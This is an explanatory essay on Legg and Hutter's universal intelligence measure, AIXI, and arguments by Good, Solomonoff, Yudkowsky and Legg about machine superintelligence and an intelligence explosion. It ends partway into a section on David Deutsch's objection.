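# Universal intelligence measures in arguments for machine superintelligence and an intelligence explosion

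## Agents, superintelligence and the idea of an intelligence explosion

The universal intelligence measure is a mathematical score for how well an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions, achieves goals across all the environments that a computer program could produce. Shane Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, published a first version in 2005 and a full account in 2007. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg used the theory behind the measure to discuss machines far above the human level. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter used the same theory to ask what an intelligence explosion could amount to.

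Superintelligence is general intelligence far above the human level, and an intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond that level. Writers use different human benchmarks. The statistician I. J. Good, who started the modern discussion, compared the machine with the cleverest single person, while Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) compared it with biological humanity as a whole. Hutter reserves the term "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time, a much stronger claim than a rapid rise.

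### The agent and its environment

A hotel guest tries an unfamiliar shower. She turns the handle (an action), feels the temperature of the water (an observation), and is either comfortable or not (a reward, say 1 for comfortable and 0 for scalding or freezing). Then she turns the handle again. The environment is whatever determines the result, including the valve, the boiler, and the guest next door flushing a toilet. Strictly speaking, the agent is her rule, also called a policy, for choosing the next turn of the handle given everything that has happened so far.

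After k rounds, the history is the list of actions, observations and rewards a₁o₁r₁ a₂o₂r₂ … aₖoₖrₖ. The agent takes this list and returns the next action. The environment takes the list and that action and returns the next observation and reward. Either may involve chance.

The whole list matters because hot water takes several seconds to travel down the pipe. A bather who reacts only to the latest temperature keeps turning the tap towards hot and then scalds herself, but if she remembers her earlier turns, she can work out the delay. The description also fits a person, a chess program or a thermostat, so in principle one scale can cover all of them.

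Legg contrasts this loop with passive prediction. A chess player's moves affect what she sees next, whereas an astronomer who forecasts the movements of the planets cannot change them. Legg does not assume that the opponent plays well, though game theorists typically do. The reward gives the agent its goals, and Hutter doubts that anyone can define rationality without goals, because a machine that kept producing true theorems but never used them would not seem very intelligent.

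### Computability and the length of programs

Mathematicians call a function computable if some fixed program gives the right output for every input after finitely many steps. Many well-defined functions are not computable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, a program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the result, looping if the result is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs for ever", so the checker would be wrong about that program. A function can be computable even if computing it takes far too long in practice. For example, a chess program that searched every line of play to the end of the game would be hopelessly slow on any real computer, but what it calculates is still computable.

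Turing modeled a program as a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine by reading a description of it, followed by its input, and producing the same output. An ordinary computer runs programs in the same way, but with finite memory. Hutter assumes that a Turing machine could calculate everything in nature, including human minds (the physical form of the Church–Turing thesis), though he adds that his conclusions seldom depend on this. If this assumption holds, a measure that covers all computable environments includes every environment an agent could actually meet.

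Programs also give a way of saying how simple something is. Take two strings of twenty digits:

- 01010101010101010101
- 01101000111010110010

A program for the regular one can be "print 01 ten times". For the irregular one there seems to be nothing better than "print" followed by the string itself. At twenty digits the saving is slight, but at a million digits the program for the regular string is only a few characters longer than before, while the program for a patternless string is about a million digits long. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

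K(x) = min { length of p : the machine U, running program p, outputs x }

U is the reference machine, the universal computer on which program lengths are measured. If V is another universal machine, a translator program of some fixed length c lets U run V's programs, so switching between the machines changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every string. That constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can matter a great deal for short ones, because one can design a universal machine on which the irregular string above has a one-bit program.

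Most strings are irregular. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but far fewer short programs, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. K, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, is also incomputable. Any program that prints the string gives an upper bound on K, but to be sure that no shorter program prints it, one would have to know which of the shorter programs ever stop, which is Turing's halting problem. Both facts affect Legg and Hutter's measure, because it gives more weight to environments produced by shorter programs.

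### Good's argument

Good had worked with Turing on early computer designs. His argument, in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes up a single paragraph. Spelled out, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
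3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would in turn be better designers, and could design better machines still.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good left step 4 implicit. He concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations often omit this condition.

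The first round of improvement in Good's argument holds up fairly well. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to design a machine better than itself, provided one is possible. The weak point is the continuation to an explosion, which Good called unquestionable. Machines with scores of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 get better at every step, but a sequence that continues this way never reaches 2. The argument for an explosion therefore needs a further assumption about the size of the steps.

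The philosopher David Chalmers called that addition the proportionality thesis, and Yudkowsky (2013) quotes it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The thesis is that, among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Because δ is a difference between two scores, the thesis has no definite content without a scale for measuring intelligence.

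Good considered what it would cost to go from human-level to superhuman machines. B. V. Bowden had remarked on television that building a machine with the intelligence of a man would be pointless, since it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. He had made a similar guess in Good (1962), *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that going from the latent intelligence of a small lizard to that of a baby might multiply the expense many times over, but going on to that of the baby Newton would add only a small percentage. He offered no measurements to support these guesses. His predicted dates were also wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in the later paper he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would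 arrive within the twentieth century.

### Solomonoff's doubling argument

Ray Solomonoff quantified the idea in 1985. Hutter later extended Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference from prediction to action. Most readers know the argument from a condensed version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who was later at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hutter quotes that version and calls it the most compelling argument for a singularity.

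Computing speed doubles every two years. Suppose each doubling takes researchers two years of work, and that computer-based AIs as capable as the researchers now take over. After two years, the AIs have doubled the speed of computers, including the ones they run on. They now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on.

| Doubling | Speed of the workers during it | Calendar time | Total elapsed |
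|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 4 | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 8 | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10th | 512 | about 34 hours | 3.996 years |

After n doublings the elapsed time is 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years, which never reaches 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The four-year figure assumes that the speed-up happens in jumps. If the workers got faster continuously, the same rule would give about 2.9 years, which is still finite.

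This conclusion holds only if the workers' speed grows faster than the difficulty of designing faster computers, however. Suppose each doubling takes r times as much work as the one before. The steps then last 2, r, r²/2, … years, and for r below 2 they add up to 4/(2 − r) years. With r = 1.5, the infinity point moves out to eight years. With r = 2, every doubling takes two years, which is the ordinary exponential growth that people achieved without AI. With r = 3, progress slows down from the start.

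The original argument has more parts. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked with the cost of computing, which he took to halve every four years, and with a budget. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people and setting its size at the start to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

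dc/dt = R·x  and  d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The community grows as fast as money can buy computing power for it, and the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. The constant A is about 0.173, which reproduces the four-year halving when c stays at 1. Together the two equations give

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The quantity reaches infinity at a definite time because its growth rate is proportional to its square. If the rate were proportional to the quantity itself, the quantity would stay finite at every date. Solomonoff puts the time to infinity at 4.62 years for R = 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. He gives 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01.

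Solomonoff then estimated the costs in dollars. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost ten million dollars, so ten thousand of them, his stand-in for the computer science community, would cost 100 billion. Forty years of repeated halving would reduce this to 100 million. Spending ten million a year from that point corresponds to R = 0.1, for which the model reaches infinity about eleven years later. Solomonoff did not believe this result, writing that an infinity in science usually means that the equations are breaking down. He settled for a community that grows by a factor of at least 100 in those eleven years. He also acknowledged that the continued fall in cost rested partly on "faith based on performance of the past", since it would require undiscovered technologies.

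### What grows, and how far

The economist Robin Hanson almost immediately raised a good objection to Yudkowsky's condensed argument on an internet mailing list, pointing out that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, answered with the four-year sum. He argued that if computer power goes to infinity, it exceeds what any task requires, however steeply the difficulty rises. This holds for every task except doubling computer power, whose difficulty he had assumed to stay fixed. Hanson (1996) replied the next day under the same subject line that "Computer power does not equal smartness" and that a doubling every two subjective years needs a more detailed argument.

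His first point also applies to Solomonoff, though with less force. Solomonoff does specify what grows, namely computing power per dollar and, through it, the size of a research community. Both can be measured, but neither is intelligence. Ten thousand copies of a competent researcher, or one researcher working ten thousand times faster, might not have the ideas that a much cleverer one would have. (Hutter calls a rapid rise in computing resources alone a speed explosion.) Solomonoff evidently saw this gap, and in an afterthought to the paper he proposed that multiplying a single machine's capacity by n raises its scientific productivity by much more than n, because the parts of one machine share everything they know, while human colleagues can communicate only in words. The conjecture is reasonable, but his evidence for it is a comparison with pairs of scientists who communicate well or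 badly. Good's argument, by contrast, is about intelligence itself, but he gives no unit for it.

It is equally uncertain whether the growth could continue indefinitely. In 1962 Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling below the level of gifted people, and thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. An editor of the volume added a note that even a very high-quality artificial intelligence might be unable to solve some scientific problems for a very long time. Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out a singularity in the strict sense for computing resources, but he thinks today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the remaining growth would approximate one fairly well.

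By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved from the doubling sum to the question that Hanson had raised. He wrote that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally, and he asked what return an AI gets when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He borrowed a number k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor leads to. With k below 1 the reaction dies away, with k slightly above 1 it grows steadily, and with k well above 1 it explodes. In an example of the low case, an amount of work w produces an improvement of only log(w), so an AI that puts in 1,000 units gains 6.908 (in natural logarithms). If it adds that gain to its effort, it next gains 6.915, and after that the figure barely changes. At the other extreme he pointed to human evolution, in which substantial gains in mental ability did not take exponentially longer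 to appear. He left the true value of k as an open problem.

All of these cases assume some quantity by which to measure the returns. Chalmers avoided defining intelligence by arguing that many capacities correlate with it, that these might explode, and that intelligence might therefore explode too. Hutter mostly agreed, but objected that this gives no idea of what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would look like. He and Legg had already built a measure that could serve as the missing quantity, written Υ (upsilon), which assigns every agent a number between zero and one.

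## How the universal intelligence measure scores an agent

The measure grew out of a collection of about seventy definitions of intelligence, which Legg and Hutter (2007) reprint in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. Of these, 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including one of their own. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, described intelligence in terms of judgement and good sense. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, defined it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and the psychologist Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure.

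Legg and Hutter identified three features that recur in definitions of intelligence. Intelligence belongs to an individual interacting with an environment, it relates to the individual's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the individual adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features into an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) uses "general ability" in an earlier version of the definition, but the meaning is the same.

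Not every definition in the collection supports this reading. Lewis Terman equated intelligence with abstract thinking, and Ray Kurzweil included the good use of limited resources in his definition. Legg and Hutter (2007) give the full account of the measure in *Universal Intelligence*, where they draw their informal definition from ten examples chosen because they take a similar view. Other definitions list capacities such as reasoning and planning. Legg and Hutter answer that an agent without these capacities would fail in many environments, so a measure of success covers them indirectly, along with any useful capacities that people lack. They also accept that nobody can show one definition to be objectively correct, and claim only that some are more concise, precise and general than others.

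### The formula, term by term

The formal version is a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. E contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ in bits.

A game from the 2007 paper illustrates V. A player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head is right half the time, always guessing zero is right a quarter of the time, and guessing at random is right a third of the time. If a correct guess in round k pays 2^(−k) dollars, perfect guessing would earn ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar, and the three strategies have V equal to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.33. If the coins are biased, an agent that counts the heads and adjusts its guesses may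 do better than all three.

In the original game every correct guess pays a full dollar, so over endless rounds any reasonably competent player wins an infinite total. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, but this requires choosing how much the future counts. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36. The second catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900. A discount factor of 0.95 per round makes an agent look about 20 rounds ahead, which favours the first agent, while a factor close enough to 1 favours the second. Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure, but each discount factor gives a different one.

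They therefore put the condition on the environments. Each may give rewards at any time, provided that the total stays at or below 1, a figure that is only a choice of unit. Some environments give nearly all their reward in the first ten rounds and others give none before the millionth, so, as Legg notes in his thesis, the set E already covers every possible preference between sooner and later rewards.

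One objection is that rewards in the physical world need not stay below 1. Legg and Hutter reply that reward is an interpretation of the world's state. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the world, and the limit would apply to the goal system. For simplicity, they make the goal system part of the environment. They could not make it part of the agent, because an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum.

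The measure restricts E, the set of environments, to computable ones for both practical and theoretical reasons. Most conceivable environments have no finite description, so no computer could run them as a test, and they contain too little structure for an agent to learn anything. Computable environments can still involve chance, because a short program can describe the probabilities of a fair coin even though no program prints a typical infinite sequence of its tosses.

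### The weights

Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter set the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. If an intelligence test shows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure of intelligence should, on average, give higher scores to agents that prefer simple explanations. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long therefore gets the weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight, and a ten-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth.

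An environment's complexity is different from its difficulty. An intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is very easy, but it still gets a small weight because it is complex. Legg thinks that weighting problems by the complexity of their simplest good solution might also have some merit, but he keeps to the stricter reading of Occam's razor.

According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all search methods do equally well when averaged over all problems with equal weight. Edmonds argued that universal intelligence is therefore impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems do not apply because their measure weights environments unequally. They are correct, but this means that the ranking of agents depends heavily on the choice of weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by the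 quality of decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for Legg and Hutter's weights.

The weighting must favour simple environments to some extent. Infinitely many positive weights can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero, and only finitely many environments fall below any given complexity, so sufficiently complex environments must each get very little weight. But this argument does not require the weight to halve with each additional bit of complexity.

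Υ always lies between 0 and 1, because V does and the weights add up to at most 1. Legg and Hutter measure K on a machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another. If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n). The same run of tosses cannot produce two valid programs, because one would be the beginning of the other, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Each weight is the probability of a different program, the shortest one for its environment, so the weights also add up to at most 1.

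### Three environments and three agents

Suppose that there are only three environments. In each, the agent has a left button, a right button and a screen.

- "Left pays" has a complexity of 2 bits. Pressing left in round k pays 2^(−k).
- "Alternation" has a complexity of 3 bits. From round 2 onwards, pressing a different button from the previous round pays 2^(−(k−1)).
- "Board game" has a complexity of 5 bits. After the first press a board appears on the screen, the agent enters its moves as sequences of left and right, and a win pays 1.

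The weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. The random agent tosses a coin for every press. The specialist plays the board game perfectly but tosses a coin if no board appears. The generalist applies one crude rule to everything. It repeats its last press if that press earned a reward and otherwise switches. Its first press is random.

In "left pays", the generalist has an even chance of earning ½ in the first round. After that it always presses left and earns the remaining ½, so V is 0.75. In "alternation", its first press earns nothing, so it switches and earns ½. It then repeats the rewarded press and earns nothing, so it switches again and earns ⅛. The total is ½ + ⅛ + 1/32 + … = ⅔. In the board game, it enters nonsense and loses.

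| Agent | Left pays (weight 1/4) | Alternation (weight 1/8) | Board game (weight 1/32) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.219 |
| Generalist | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.271 |

The specialist plays the board game perfectly but scores only 1/32 more than the random agent, while the generalist scores 1/12 more with a mediocre rule that works in two simple environments. Any real board game would need a much longer program. At 20 bits, the specialist would score less than one millionth more than the random agent. If the game needed only 3 bits, the specialist would score 0.313 and outscore the generalist. Which agent ranks higher therefore depends on the lengths of the programs, which depend on the reference machine.

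The best possible score in this example is 13/32, or about 0.406. An agent can reach it by pressing left first and then working out from the result which environment it is in. When the measure includes all computable environments, no agent can get the maximum score in every one. For example, "Left pays" has a mirror image in which pressing right earns the reward, and no first press is correct in both.

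### From random play to AIXI

Legg and Hutter rank several agents in the same way, and Legg discusses them again in Chapter 4 of his thesis. The lowest-ranked agent acts at random. It scores above zero because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, but it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern. Legg and Hutter say that only an agent that tried to perform badly would do worse.

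Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also gets a very low score, because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. Legg notes in the thesis that an agent that can learn to predict only the sequences 0000… and 1111… scores higher than Deep Blue, since those sequences have much shorter programs than chess does. He admits that this is counter-intuitive, but thinks such cases arise only with specialized artificial systems, because any person who can play chess could easily learn to predict a row of zeros. In 2008 he wrote that, by this measure, AI research had gone backwards when it turned from simple general systems to powerful narrow ones.

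The next agent is a basic learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each combination of observation and action. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Such a table can pick up some regularity in almost every environment, so Legg and Hutter rank this agent above both a random agent and Deep Blue.

Its memory is too short for a problem like "alternation", however, because the right action depends on the agent's own previous action, which is not in the table. A second learner, whose table covers the last two rounds, can solve it. But both learners consider only the next reward. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom in round k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4), climbing gives nothing, and sliding down in round k+1 gives 2^(−k−1). Over two rounds, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as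 resting twice. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while a third learner, which adds up its estimates for the next two rewards, climbs.

These rankings match what most people would say about the agents, but they rest on informal arguments about environments "in general". The arguments also leave out a drawback of longer memory. A table that covers two rounds has many more entries to fill, so the agent learns more slowly and may collect less than the basic learner in an environment that gives rewards early. Longer memory probably leads to a higher score overall, but Legg and Hutter do not prove this. They acknowledge that for more complex agents, it is usually hard to establish which scores higher.

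AIXI has the highest score. It always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, given its history and the weights 2^(−K). It ranks first by construction, because Hutter defined AIXI, then defined an ordering of agents with AIXI at the top, and he and Legg derived Υ from that ordering. Legg concludes that AIXI's score is an upper bound on the intelligence of all future machines, however powerful their hardware and algorithms.

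### Where a human falls

Legg and Hutter mention a human pressing buttons on a keyboard as one possible agent, but they don't give it a score or even a rough position in the series. They expect a person to find and exploit the pattern in very simple environments, but say it is hard to know what would happen in more complex ones. Much of the human brain is set up to process signals from the human senses, which makes it rather specialised compared with the full range of computable environments. They suggest that a person might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms, but say this is difficult to tell without experiments. Legg repeats the passage almost word for word in his thesis.

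The series has a known lowest and highest agent, with a few simple learners near the bottom, but it does not show whether people are close to those learners or to AIXI. Legg and Hutter wrote in their 2007 paper that if someone proved that no feasible machine could exceed a certain score, and people exceeded it, then something in the human mind would have to be incomputable, but they knew of no such limit.

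### Properties of the scale

An agent's Υ doesn't depend on how humans or other agents score, whereas an IQ is a position within a population, with the average set at 100. Legg and Hutter think a population-based score would work badly for machines, because some could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population would change with every advance in technology.

Terms such as "human-level" therefore have to be defined in some other way. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, is inspired by the score but defines its two main levels by comparison with people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly the level of a median human. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Since people become more capable as their tools improve, the report fixes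 the comparison group as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

The scores also form a continuous range. Suppose that an agent in the three-environment example tosses a fair coin at the start and follows either the random rule or the generalist's rule from then on. Its score is the average of the two rules' scores, 0.229. With a biased coin, it could have any score between those two. The same method works for any two agents, so the scores of all possible agents fill the interval from the lowest to the highest. Unless people already have the maximum score, some possible agents score just above them and others far above, although this does not show how to build one. Genewein and colleagues rely on this continuum when they leave the thresholds for AGI and ASI imprecise. They also warn that real systems' abilities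 may be jagged, far above the human level at some tasks and below it at others.

E includes environments for every computable goal. Some reward curing a disease, some reward spreading one, and a great many reward sequences of button presses that nobody cares about. A high score means that an agent is good at getting whatever its environment rewards, whether or not the reward is worth having. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the tasks to those of current or future human interest, but note that a hard restriction would invalidate many of the optimality results for AIXI.

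Finally, the score does not take computing time into account. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits for each action, so an action receives the same reward whether it took a microsecond or a century to compute. A faster computer can raise the score only if it lets the agent choose different actions. Learning from few observations does raise the score, because an agent that finds the pattern early collects more of the reward.

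Legg and Hutter defend leaving computing resources out of their measure, although some other definitions of intelligence include limits on them. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They consider efficiency an important but separate property. The philosopher Ned Block raised the example of a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every answer in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter respond that such a machine would deserve its high score if it succeeded in a huge range of environments. The rat example is a good argument for keeping efficiency out of the definition. But the omission matters a lot to someone who wants to know what can be built, because the scale includes agents that no computer could run.

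### Why nobody can compute the score

No program can calculate Υ. Legg and Hutter give the incomputability of K as the reason, but no program can calculate V for every environment either. An environment could run some program, one step per round, and give a reward of 1 only in the round when that program stops, whatever the agent does. V is then 1 if the program stops and 0 if it runs forever, so calculating V for every such environment would solve the halting problem.

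One can approximate a computable agent's score from below by running the agent in more environments for more rounds, and raising an environment's weight whenever a shorter program for it is found. The running total never falls and converges on the true score, but there is no general way to tell how close it is. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) therefore calls the measure "only asymptotically computable" and says that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

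Legg and Hutter consider this acceptable in a definition, and compare their definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence. A sequence is random if it contains no regularity, but nobody can check for every possible regularity. Statisticians check for many and accept that they may have missed one. If they instead defined a random sequence as one that passes those checks, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passes them all. Legg and Hutter would likewise rather improve the tests of intelligence than weaken the definition to fit the tests. They say the measure in its pure form is useful only for theory, such as comparing mathematically defined learning algorithms. Nineteen years later, Genewein and colleagues still describe their own use of the score as "not literal".

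## The argument that human intelligence is not the upper limit

Legg argued that machines could exceed human intelligence in the last chapter of his thesis, in a section headed "Are super intelligent machines possible?" He complained that researchers in 2008 treated the topic as almost taboo and assured the public that the most intelligent computer in the world was perhaps as smart as an ant. His stated aim was only to show that the possibility "cannot be completely discounted". He thought the consequences would be so large that even a small probability deserved serious study. The section discusses brains, wires and computers, and does not include the formula for Υ.

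### Brains and machines

Legg starts by giving counterexamples to three common beliefs about machines, that they are strictly logical, that they can only do what someone programmed them to do, and that they cannot surpass their creators. AI programs often rely on rules of thumb instead of strict logic, and some have found designs their programmers never thought of. Chess and backgammon programs beat every human player, including the people who wrote them, and one checkers program plays a provably perfect game.

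Another objection is that people have some special ingredient that machines lack, perhaps a non-physical consciousness. Legg calls this a form of vitalism, the old belief that living things need a force outside ordinary physics. He admits that nobody can rule out such an ingredient until someone builds an intelligent machine without it. But scientists have explained many apparent mysteries by physical laws, and he sees no evidence that the brain is an exception.

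This shows only that machines can beat their makers at particular tasks. A perfect checkers program would have a very low Υ, for the same reason Deep Blue does. Legg argues mainly by comparing the brain with what engineers can build.

He begins with the size of the adult brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses 25 watts. A large supercomputer in 2008 filled a room twice the size of a basketball court and used 10 megawatts, which is 400,000 times as much power. Unlike an animal's brain, a machine doesn't have to be carried around, so it can stay next to a power station if necessary.

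The brain's components are also large and slow. Legg compares axons, the fibres that carry signals between nerve cells, with the wires on a microchip of the time:

| | Axon | Microchip wire | Advantage of the wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | about 1 micrometre | 45 nanometres | about 20 times thinner |
| Signal speed | up to 75 metres per second | 300 million metres per second | 4 million times faster |
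| Signals per second | at most a few hundred | 4 billion | 20 million times as many |

The figure of 300 million metres per second for signal speed is too high, because that is the speed of light in a vacuum and signals in a chip travel more slowly. But Legg concludes only that one could improve on axons by "at least a few orders of magnitude", which the comparison easily supports.

Finally, he doubts that the brain's algorithm is the best one for every problem. Savants, people with extraordinary powers of memory or calculation, store information far more slowly and less accurately than a computer, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic. A machine could use a different specialized algorithm for each kind of problem. It could also pass on its knowledge by copying it, without years of education.

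Legg points out that machines already carry more, fly higher, move faster and see further than the most able animals, and asks why intelligence should be any different. He adds that even if machines more intelligent than humans are possible in principle, designing and building one "could be beyond our capabilities".

### The argument in four steps

Legg does not connect this comparison to his formula. He does rely on the definition behind it a few pages later, where he writes that a superintelligent machine would by definition be able to achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments. If the comparison is combined with his chapter on the measure, the argument runs:

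1. An agent's intelligence is what Υ measures.
2. Some possible agents have much higher scores than people.
3. Nothing in physics confines machines to the human score.
4. So machines far more intelligent than people are possible.

Step 1 proposes what the word "intelligence" should mean, and the formula states that proposal without giving any reason to accept it. The formula is relevant to step 2 because it makes AIXI's score the maximum, but step 2 also depends on a fact about people that no formula contains. Step 3 depends entirely on physics and engineering.

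One objection to step 1 is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than a human" has no definite meaning. A calculator is better than a person at arithmetic and worse at everything else. Υ defines the phrase, but only for one choice of weights. Legg's comparison of brains and machines avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on a particular formula. If a machine did better than people in nearly every environment, it would score higher under almost any choice of weights.

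### How much room there is above people

Under the formula, an agent can score far above people only if people score well below the maximum, and nobody has computed a human score. If the maximum were 0.90 and people scored 0.89, no agent could beat them by more than 0.01, however much computing power it had.

In 2012, Hutter asked whether people are so low on the scale that a rise towards the maximum would look like an intelligence explosion to them, or so high that even machines with enormous computing power "would just be more intelligent but not incomprehensibly so". He takes the second possibility seriously because behaviour once considered irrational has often turned out to be rational for a suitable goal, so people may already be "near-optimal goal achievers". He doubts this, but says he cannot rule it out.

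I think this reason is weaker than it looks.

Any behaviour is optimal for some goal, so an observer can always reinterpret a failure as success at a different goal. Someone who loses a chess game to a child, for example, may have wanted the child to win. This reinterpretation does not raise the person's score on Υ, because the environment sets the rewards, and someone who pursues another goal collects less of them.

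Hutter argues by extrapolation that human intelligence is not the upper limit. Dogs are more intelligent than worms, and people are more intelligent than dogs, and the difference is not merely speed in either case. He sees no good reason why people should be near the top of the scale of possible biological intelligence, and even less reason why they should be near the top of a scale that includes machines. The extrapolation makes agents more intelligent than people plausible, but it does not show how much more intelligent they could be, because worms, dogs and people would rank in the same order even if people were close to the upper limit.

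Legg strengthens the argument by remarking in his thesis that natural evolution favours whatever spreads an animal's genes, and that intelligence helps with this more in some ecological niches than in others. Evolution was also limited to brains that an animal could carry and feed. It would be a remarkable coincidence if this process had brought humans close to the best possible score.

People also do clearly badly in some simple environments. Suppose an environment keeps a hidden number. In each round it multiplies the number by a fixed constant, adds another constant, and keeps the last nine digits. The screen shows 1 if the result is at least 500 million and 0 otherwise, and from round 200 onwards the agent earns a reward for each correct guess of the next digit shown. Programmers have long used rules of this kind to imitate randomness. To an unaided person, the digits would look like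 coin tosses, and the person would guess correctly about half the time. A program that tried every combination of constants and starting numbers would almost certainly have found the rule by round 200, and would then guess correctly every time. The search would take far too long on a real computer, but computation time does not affect an agent's Υ score.

This shows that unaided people score below the maximum, but not by how much, and nobody has added up the differences. Each environment of this sort has a tiny weight, and people probably do well in the simple environments that count most.

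### From better hardware to a higher score

A weak version of step 3, that physics does not make the human score an upper limit, is hard to deny. If Hutter is right that a computer could calculate everything in nature, including human minds, then some program makes the same choices as a given person and has the same score. Adding a perfect memory and a fast search for hidden rules would raise that score, since the program could use them in environments like the one above and otherwise act as before.

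A machine needs more than this to score far above people on Υ, and much of Legg's evidence is only indirectly relevant to whether one could. Thinner and faster wires raise Υ only if they lead to better choices, so Legg's point about algorithms is more relevant than his figures for axons. But his examples of better algorithms mostly involve storage and arithmetic.

Hutter makes a similar point about computing power in general. Some AI algorithms give better results the longer they run, and on well-defined search and planning problems they can eventually reach the best answer. On more realistic problems, which usually involve learning, many algorithms stop improving before they reach it. AIXI would make the best use of unlimited computing power, which no real machine has.

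Legg's own figures also show that greater size and energy use do not necessarily mean more computation. He estimated that the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, each carrying up to about 100 signals per second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations per second. The world's fastest supercomputer in 2008 performed 10¹⁵, so by this estimate a 25-watt brain did ten times as much computing. Supercomputers have since passed 10¹⁶ operations per second, but Legg warned that nobody would know how much computing power intelligence needs until a simulation succeeded.

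### Deutsch's objection

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, denies that any machine could understand things that people never could. In Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a recorded talk, he calls artificial general intelligence inevitable, though very hard to achieve, and says that machines with it would be people.

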